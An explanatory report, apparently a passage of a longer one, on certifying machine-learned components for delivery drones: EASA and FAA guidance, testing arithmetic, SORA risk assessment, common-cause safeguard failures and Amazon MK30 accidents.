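Next, the developer defines the operational design domain. For a runway detector, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* specifies a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the image, in clear daylight and without fog. Only one runway may lie in the expected position relative to the aircraft. A similar definition for the landing pad would conflict with Amazon's plan to fly in Florida from 6 a.m. to 10:30 p.m. Requiring clear daylight would rule out at least two hours of every operating day in summer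 and about six in December, so the company would have to shorten its day or train the network for darkness.

This kind of mismatch is easy to overlook. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole operation into a domain for the network, and on tracing one to the other.

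The developer then sets a limit for each of the detector's two kinds of error. If the detector misses the pad, the drone climbs and tries again, so one miss per 100 landings may be tolerable. If it mistakes a car roof for the pad, the drone may land on the car. Suppose the developer allows this error once per 100,000 landings.

The data need requirements too. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to check that their data are complete, correctly labelled and representative of the domain. If the team divides the domain into five ranges of height, four levels of light, three conditions of the pad (clean, wet or covered in leaves) and five types of surrounding ground, it gets 300 combinations. It can then count the images in each and collect more where there are few. This would reveal a missing combination, such as a wet pad at sunset, but only if the team had listed the conditions involved.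 The team must also keep all images from one landing together, either in the training set or in the test set. Consecutive images are so similar that splitting them would mean testing the network on images almost identical to those it was trained on.

EASA relies least on the training step, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Developers train the network on the ground and freeze it before flight. They record the data, settings and versions so that an engineer investigating a strange output can trace how that version was produced. A developer that wants credit for the training software has to qualify that software too, but EASA prefers to concentrate on the frozen network.

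To measure generalisation, the developer tests the network on new images from its domain and calculates an upper limit for its error rate. If it gets 10 of 10,000 independent images wrong, the measured rate is 0.1% and the 95% limit is about 0.17%. But if those images came from only 200 landings, they aren't independent, and the developer has to count landings instead. Even if the detector finds the pad on all 200, the 95% limit for its miss rate is about 1.5%, which is above the required one in 100. Meeting that requirement takes about 300 landings without a miss, which a site with 1,000 flights a day can complete in less than a day.

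The limit on false pads is much harder to demonstrate because it requires 300,000 landings without a false pad. These would take 300 days at the same site, with a person or another system ready to stop the drone each time.

Theoretical guarantees might reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) try to build a certification argument from mathematical guarantees about the training process, supplemented by practical measures. However, many classical guarantees get weaker as the number of weights grows. For a large network, the upper bound they give on the error rate may exceed 100%, in which case it provides no evidence of reliability.

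After that, the developer has to check the network as installed. A network trained on powerful computers often has to run on a small chip with less precise arithmetic, and the conversion can change its outputs. For the pad detector, the developer can run the whole test set on the drone's computer and compare the results with the original network's results. If the developer later changes the chip, EASA expects it to determine which earlier checks it must repeat.

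Finally, the company monitors the detector in service. This is fairly easy for a detector that finds landing pads, because electrical contacts on the pad can confirm whether the drone landed in the right place. Suppose a site normally has 10 misses in 1,000 landings a day and one day has 25. If misses were independent, a day with 25 or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 days, so the company should look for a cause, such as faded paint or a dirty lens. The company gets no such feedback on a wire detector, because a flight looks normal in the records when the drone passes safely under a wire it didn't detect.

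### What regulators will accept in late 2026

Little of this process is binding yet.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists people or works with them | Published in March 2024 as non-binding guidance |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
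| EASA's rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General standards for AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet published its responses in September |
| ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard | Networks trained on labelled examples and frozen before flight, up to level C | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| FAA's roadmap | Principles and research plans | Version I, published in July 2024; approvals go case by case |

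EASA (2026) reserves the term "advanced automation" for systems that operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A delivery drone whose coordinator watches a dozen flights seems closer to this category than to AI that assists or cooperates with a person, so the 2025 proposal may not cover it. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

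A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing the industry standard. Their 2025 presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, put publication in June 2026, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives the current target date and schedules reports on use cases and reinforcement learning for June 2027. The first edition will apply to aircraft with and without crews. It would suit the landing-pad detector, which learns from labelled pictures, if the detector needs no more than level C. It won't cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, such as MonoRace's controller or the policy that Zongo and Wei used to keep drones apart.

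Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has set a similar limit and will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. The FAA starts from individual projects and expects to write general guidance later. Its first example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network meets the rules. This is a precedent, but for a level D component whose advice the pilot can ignore. (Cofer, one of the paper's authors, works for Collins.) In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical networks might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

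The FAA also worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished network. It wants measurements of the network's expected error, how confident one can be in its output, and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. The worry is justified because a careful team can follow every step and still produce a poor detector. But measuring the finished network brings back the problem of 300,000 landings, so records of the data and training remain useful. Reviewers can use them to find gaps in a test set before a drone encounters the missing conditions in flight.

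### Proving the network, or proving what surrounds it

The other strategy is to treat the network as untrusted and prove that the monitor and recovery function around it work, as in ASTM's F3269. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) accepts that safety monitors built with traditional techniques can limit the whole system's behaviour and make its AI component less critical. EASA is stricter in one respect. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system. An independent monitor is a much better reason for a reduction, but the developer would still have to persuade EASA that the monitor works.

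The landing pad example shows how much this strategy can help. Suppose the company prints a code on the pad that includes 16 check digits, each 0 or 1. The network proposes a place to land, and a short conventional program reads the code there. If the check fails, the drone climbs away. A random pattern would pass about once in 65,536 tries ($2^{16}$). If the network proposes a false pad in one of every 1,000 landings, the drone would land on a false pad about once in 65 million landings.

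The company then needs only 3,000 landings without a false pad to support its figure for the network, which takes three days instead of 300. It must meet the higher standard when developing the program that reads the code, but engineers know how to do that. Leaves on the pad will make the check fail more often, which uses more time and battery. Someone could lay out a copy of the code, so the drone should also compare the pad's position with its map.

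The check works because confirming an answer is much easier than finding it. The same is true of several other learned functions. A conventional program can check each point of a learned planner's route against the map and the geofence. It can also check that the tilt and speed a learned controller commands are within fixed limits.

Perception often lacks such a check, especially when the network reports that nothing is there. A program can check a reported landing pad by looking at the reported location, but to check a report of no wires ahead, it would have to search the whole image for wires, which is the task the network was needed for. The same problem applies to a detector of other aircraft, since a radio receiver that picks up nothing doesn't show that the sky is empty.

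The FAA asks a related question about run-time assurance: if the backup can guarantee safe performance, why isn't it the primary system? In flight control, a backup that hovers can keep the drone safe for a while, but it can't deliver parcels. The question is harder to answer for perception, because a trusted program that found every wire the network missed would make the network unnecessary. A trusted short-range sensor, such as the radar for power lines, is a partial answer for slow flight.

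Where no trusted check exists, the developer has to prove that the network itself is reliable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Schlichting and colleagues (2026) describe producing the evidence EASA wants about how a network represents its surroundings as an open problem. They trained a network to locate key points of a runway, broke down its internal activity into components that people can interpret, and tested whether its predictions relied mostly on the meaningful ones. This method could expose a detector that finds runways by the colour of the grass beside them, which an ordinary test might miss if all the test airports had similar grass. It doesn't produce a failure rate, so it can support a long test but not replace one.

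A second network with a different sensor might also help, depending on how often both networks fail together, which the developer would have to measure. Neither network would be trusted in the sense of F3269.

For now, it is more practical to treat a steering policy trained by reinforcement learning as untrusted, because the first edition of the joint standard won't cover it and a monitor can check most of its commands. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report that assessed run-time assurance among other methods, still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. These are needed most for networks that have to detect wires, people and silent aircraft, because a monitor that limits the policy's commands still needs their positions.

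## Whether the safeguards fail independently: the arithmetic and the accidents

Even a well-tested neural network will sometimes be wrong, so a drone flying over houses needs several safeguards, and its safety depends on how often they fail together. Regulators have a method for judging a whole operation before it starts. Accidents involving Amazon's MK30 delivery drone give some idea of how real failures compare with what such methods assume.

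### How SORA rates an operation

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for deriving safety requirements from a description of a planned operation. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), with contributions from staff at Amazon Prime Air and its competitors Wing and Zipline. The EU adopted this version through EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Amazon's delivery drones in the US fly under FAA exemptions instead, but SORA is still useful for assessing them.

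SORA sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. In airspace where pilots are mostly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, it also sets a target of fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours. EASA explains that these targets match the risk that crewed aircraft already pose to bystanders.

The assessment starts with the risk to people on the ground. The operator looks up a ground risk class from 1 to 10, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density it will fly over. A drone 2 metres across with the MK30's top speed of 32.5 m/s is in class 3 over remote land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, and class 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000. Each tenfold rise in density adds one to the class.

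The operator can then subtract points from the class for measures that protect people, with each point representing roughly 90% less risk. The class drops by one if roofs would shelter most people from the impact, and a well-tested parachute can lower it by one or two more.

Air risk has four classes, from class a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to class d, where the drone is likely to meet many. A higher class calls for better detect-and-avoid equipment. The ground and air classes together determine a "specific assurance and integrity level" from I to VI, which is how sure the authority must be that the operation will stay under control. The table gives the level for the example drone over a suburb.

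| Measures credited | Ground risk class | Level in air risk class b | Level in air risk class c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | V |
| Shelter | 5 | IV | IV |
| Shelter and a parachute worth one point | 4 | III | IV |

In the quieter airspace, the parachute lowers the level from IV to III. At level IV, EASA itself verifies the drone's design, while at level III a national authority may accept the designer's own statement. In the busier airspace, the parachute doesn't change the level because it doesn't protect the people in other aircraft.

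The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, in areas such as design, maintenance, weather and crew training. SORA grades each measure's "robustness" as low, medium or high, based on how well the measure works or how good the evidence for it is, whichever is weaker. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 therefore earns no points if the only evidence is the applicant's own statement.

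Flight tests can supply some of the evidence. EASA asks for at least 30 hours without a loss of control at level I, 300 at level II and 3,000 at level III. "Loss of control" here includes any situation "whose outcome highly relies on providence". By the calculation used earlier for learned components, 3,000 such hours rule out a rate above about one loss of control per 1,000 hours. EASA doesn't consider this kind of testing feasible at level IV and above.

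### Containment, and what counts as a failure

SORA also covers cases where the drone leaves its planned area. The normal flight path is surrounded by a contingency volume, where the drone can still turn back or land. A ground risk buffer surrounds that volume, and the drone may come down there after a loss of control. The buffer normally has to be at least as wide as the drone's maximum flying height. Beyond the buffer, the operator has to consider everyone within three minutes' flight at top speed, which is about 5.9 km for the MK30.

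The drone then needs low, medium or high containment, depending mainly on how many people are in that outer area. At the low level, no single failure likely to happen in the equipment's lifetime may take the drone out of the contingency volume, unless the designer shows that the drone leaves it less than once per 1,000 flight hours. The medium and high levels also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can take the drone beyond the buffer. A termination system independent of the autopilot, like NASA's Safeguard, is one way to comply.

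The example drone would need only low containment at level III or IV if the surrounding area averages fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre and has no crowd of 40,000 or more within 1 km. The reasoning is that a drone that rarely goes out of control needs less containment. But as a result, SORA's strictest rule on single failures doesn't apply to a fairly heavy delivery drone over a suburb.

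Learned components are also hard to fit into EASA's definition of a failure, which is something that stops a component from functioning as intended. EASA adds that errors can cause failures but "are not considered failures". A broken camera has failed, but it is less clear how to class a network that runs normally and misses a wire. At medium and high containment, a separate rule requires developers to follow a recognised standard for software whose development errors could take the drone beyond the buffer. The joint industry standard for learned components is still a draft.

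### Two safeguards with one weakness

Suppose two safeguards protect against the same danger, and each fails in one of every 100 emergencies. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in one of every 10,000. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables both. If $p$ is the chance that one safeguard fails, the chance that both do is

$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

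With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this gives 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059, or about one in 1,700. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, a double failure is almost six times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
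| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 500 |

The last column assumes that a common cause disables all three safeguards. When 5% of failures are shared, adding a third safeguard barely helps, although it would make the drone 100 times safer if the safeguards failed independently. Cutting the shared part from 5% to 1% helps much more, even with only two safeguards. An engineer who can fund only one improvement should therefore usually remove something the safeguards have in common.

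Drones offer several candidates.

| Shared dependency | Safeguards that need it | What would reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Geofence, return to home, position-based safety filters, the coordinator's screen | Positioning by camera or ground transmitters |
| One height sensor | Landing detection, control of the descent, emergency landing | A comparison with air pressure, or a switch that closes on contact with the ground |
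| One map | Route planning, geofence, choice of prepared landing sites | Onboard sensors that can find what the map lacks |
| One software update | Every function it changes, on every drone that receives it | Release to a few drones first, and separate code for the monitor |
| One radio link | Commands to hold, return or land; alarms; news of closed airspace | A second link on another frequency, and instructions stored on board |

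Unlike a broken sensor, a bad update or map can affect the whole fleet on the same day. Suppose an update contains a fault that brings down one flight in 1,000. In a fleet that makes 6,000 flights a day, it would cause six crashes on the first day. If the company first installs the update on 1% of the fleet, it can expect one crash in about 17 days. But that smaller group would need about 3,000 flights, or 50 days, to have a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

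### Motors that stopped in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone dropped a parcel at a dummy house on the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report based partly on NTSB documents, describes both crashes. Faulty lidar readings had led the software to treat the drones as landed. According to the NTSB documents, a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

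Bloomberg described light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The sources agree about the software update. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. DroneDJ (2025) quotes the board's statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

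The safeguard that failed checks that the drone is on the ground before its motors stop. To do this, Amazon's previous model, the MK27, used lidar and two "squat switches", metal prongs that the ground pushes in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, two of the three sensors had to agree. The newer MK30 has no squat switches.

The value of such a vote depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor falsely indicates a landing once in 1,000 flights. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three agree on a false landing only about once in 330,000 flights. But the two identical switches can share a fault. If mud jams both of them once in 10,000 flights, they outvote a correct lidar at that rate, and the vote is only about ten times more reliable than the lidar alone.

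Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessor. Nobody can rerun the accident, but a drone 66 metres up would not have pressed a squat switch, so the old vote would probably have kept the motors running unless at least one switch had also failed.

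Nobody could have saved either drone once its motors stopped, because a fall from 66 metres takes less than four seconds. A person might have used the four minutes between the crashes to order the second drone to hold, but it would still have had to land with the same software. The published accounts don't say whether the crew could bypass the landing logic.

The precaution of testing the update before release did work, because the drones fell on a test range and not in a customer's street. Amazon voluntarily paused commercial flights in January 2025, though it said the crashes weren't the "primary reason". It also reported that dust in the Phoenix area could, in extremely rare cases, cause wrong altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Kudrna said the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so that a wrong lidar reading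 can no longer cause an accident. She declined to describe how, so outsiders can't judge whether dust or rain could still corrupt several of those inputs at once.

### An emergency landing onto a cart

During the pause, Amazon tested the MK30's emergency landing function at Pendleton. In this function, which the company calls "safe contingent landing", the drone switches to vertical flight and uses its perception system to look for a clear place to land. FLYING reports that Amazon deliberately makes the tests difficult, with fog or obstructed landing areas.

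On 21 February 2025, the team put a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it. According to the NTSB, the MK30 detected that drone and descended, but hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The board gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

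Here, one safeguard drove the drone towards a danger that another was supposed to handle. This is the same kind of conflict as the one between a terrain monitor and a geofence. The multiplication above treats each safeguard as either working or failing, so it doesn't cover cases where a manoeuvre that correctly avoids one hazard makes it harder for the next safeguard to work.

A person's best chance to intervene came after the first touchdown, when a command to cut the motors would have kept the damaged drone on the ground. In its report, the NTSB doesn't say how long the drone lay there or whether anyone tried to cut the motors. It lists the pilot's control of the aircraft among its findings but describes no action by the pilot. It also doesn't explain the second take-off or record any later change to the drone. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident, and the weather was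 clear.

Test ranges exist to find such problems, so the crash is weak evidence that the MK30 is unsafe in service. It is stronger evidence that testing each safeguard alone isn't enough.

### Two drones, one crane

The next accident happened on a delivery route. On 1 October 2025, an MK30 hit the boom of a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about 2 km from Amazon's delivery centre. The crane operator stopped work to investigate, and a second MK30 hit the same crane. The batteries of both drones caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

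Amazon's ground crews scanned the surroundings from a rooftop twice a day, in the morning and around midday. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crew scanned at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstruction. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. If scans are five hours apart, a crane that goes up at a random time between them stays unmapped for two and a half hours on average. At the rate Amazon plans for its Florida sites, about 150 drones would take off in that time.

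The drones' onboard perception should have been the second safeguard, since Amazon designed the MK30 to make an emergency landing when it meets an unexpected obstacle. The public record doesn't show whether either drone detected the boom.

The heights are also puzzling. NTSB Reports, an independent database of the board's records, puts the first drone's last recorded height at about 200 feet (61 metres), as planned, when it was 150 feet (46 metres) from the crane. The operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. The drone may have descended just before impact, or one of the figures may be wrong. FLYING reports that the second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 before contact was lost, possibly after the impact.

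A coordinator probably had no useful warning before the first collision. The second was more avoidable, because the first drone had already stopped sending data in the middle of its route. The NTSB's narrative doesn't give the time between the two collisions, but the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that they happened "within minutes of each other". A sensible rule would close the airspace around the last position of any drone that stops sending data, and hold or divert the others until somebody knows why. Software could do this in seconds. It isn't publicly known whether Amazon had such a rule.

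Amazon completed its own review within days. Niles reports in *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* that company spokesperson Terrence Clark was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been at fault. Amazon paused deliveries for two days and added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions. But AOPA argued that two crashes into the same obstacle seemed to indicate "a systemic problem".

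Both statements could be true. Each drone may have done what its designers intended, but if so, the design relied on the map to keep drones away from cranes. More frequent inspections shorten the time a crane stays off the map, but they don't give the drone a second way to detect it.

### Two cables, a year apart

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone delivered a parcel to a garden in Waco, Texas, and clipped an internet cable as it climbed away. The cable damaged its propellers, but the drone made a safe contingent landing. FLYING reports no injuries or internet outages. Amazon reported the incident to the FAA and paid for the cable's repair. The FAA opened an investigation, while the NTSB classed the incident as a "non-action event".

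On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a cable after a delivery, this time in Huntington Woods, Michigan. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026), which cites the FAA's preliminary notice, reports that the drone struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage, then became entangled in power lines. The customer, Jim Brennan, said that the cable knocked off one of the drone's propellers and that the drone still tried to climb.

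The obstacle and the phase of flight were the same in both cases, but the emergency landing worked only in Waco. The drone must still be able to fly to make such a landing, and hitting a cable can prevent that. The two safeguards, detecting the cable and landing safely after a collision, are therefore not fully independent. Whether a failure to detect the cable also prevents a safe landing depends on luck, such as which propeller the cable hits and how hard.

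The time between striking a cable and hitting a garage is too short for a remote override. People could have helped earlier by checking the garden for wires before approving the address. Brennan's household had little chance to check, because they expected a truck and then received a message that a drone would arrive in seven minutes. Amazon has since put the house on a no-drone list.

Both drones had also just come down through the air above the same garden. If a drone climbs along exactly the path it descended, its safe descent is some evidence that the path is clear, and this check doesn't need a network to recognise a wire. The check would fail if wind pushed the drone sideways or its position estimate drifted. The published accounts of the two accidents don't show what path either drone took.

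Amazon told Gil that incidents are "extremely rare" and that it uses its findings from each one to improve the service. It offered to help pay for the damage to the garage, and its team arrived within ten minutes. *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo* (Jackson and Cooper, 2026) confirms that the FAA is investigating. The NTSB told both Gil and Daleo (*Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident's Garage*, 2026) that it had not yet decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists it as an investigator. Neither Amazon nor the FAA has announced a technical change in response to the Michigan crash.

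### Whether a learned model was at fault

A trained network could have played a part in any of these accidents, but the public record doesn't establish it for a single one.

| Accident | Where a network might have been involved | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Motors cut, December 2024 | Interpreting the lidar data | A wrong altitude after a software update, with no word on whether the update changed a learned component |
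| Cart, February 2025 | Detecting the cart or choosing where to descend | A failure to stay clear, with no reason given |
| Crane, October 2025 | Detecting the boom | An outdated survey, and nothing about what the onboard sensors detected |
| Cable in Waco, November 2025 | Detecting the cable | No published cause |
| Cable in Michigan, November 2026 | Detecting the cable | An open investigation |

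If the network never detected the cable, Amazon needs a better detector or a second kind of sensor. If it did and the drone couldn't move away in time, the problem is speed or room to manoeuvre, and retraining the network won't help. Investigators could show which happened by publishing the perception software's output from the last ten seconds of each flight.

The December crashes would be instructive even if no learned model was involved, because conventional software can also shut down a working drone when it gets a wrong input. Replacing the model with handwritten rules wouldn't have fixed a landing check that relied on one bad reading.

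### From accidents to a rate

Calculating a rate from the five well-documented accidents requires the number of flights, and Amazon publishes only rough figures. In November 2026 the company told Gil that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages so far that year. At 6,000 flights a day all year, the drones would already have made almost two million flights, so the daily figure probably reflects recent growth.

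The press reported two crashes during deliveries in 2026, the one in Michigan and one in February, when an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. This count excludes test accidents, including a collision between two drones during engine-failure tests in September 2024. "Hundreds of thousands" could mean from 200,000 to nearly a million, so the table covers both ends of that range.

| | If 200,000 flights | If 1 million flights |
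|---|---|---|
| Flights per reported crash | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Crashes a year at 6,000 flights a day | 22 | 4 |
| Crashes a year at 500 million flights | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The last row uses Amazon's goal of 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At today's estimated rate, that would mean roughly 3 to 14 crashes a day.

These estimates rest on only two crashes, so the true rate could be more than three times higher or eight times lower. The count may also be incomplete, since the NTSB doesn't investigate every incident and reporters learned of the Waco strike through a video.

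They are still worth comparing with SORA's target of one death per million hours. If an average flight lasts ten minutes, the MK30 had one reported crash per 17,000 to 83,000 flight hours. The casualty formula used earlier for emergency landings gave a 0.5% chance of hitting someone in a suburb where 80% of people are indoors. If every such hit were fatal, there would be one death per 3 to 17 million hours, which is better than the target.

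That is a point in Amazon's favour, but it assumes that crashes happen at random places over the suburb. The cable strikes happened at delivery addresses, shortly after residents got a message that a drone was coming. People who go outside to watch are closer to the danger than the average resident. There have been no deaths so far, but the year's flights rule out only death rates above roughly 18 to 90 times the target.

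A low rate per hour can also add up to a large total. 500 million ten-minute flights a year take about 83 million hours, so an operator flying that many could cause up to 83 deaths a year and still meet the target.

It is much easier to measure whether two safeguards fail independently than to measure a death rate. In the example with 5% shared failures, the second safeguard fails in about six of every 100 cases where the first does, compared with one in 100 if they are independent. A few hundred recorded failures of the first safeguard would be enough to tell these apart, and most of those failures would be harmless because the second safeguard worked, as in Waco. Amazon may already have such records for cable strikes and emergency landings. Regulators could require operators to report every case in which one safeguard failed, including those that caused no harm.
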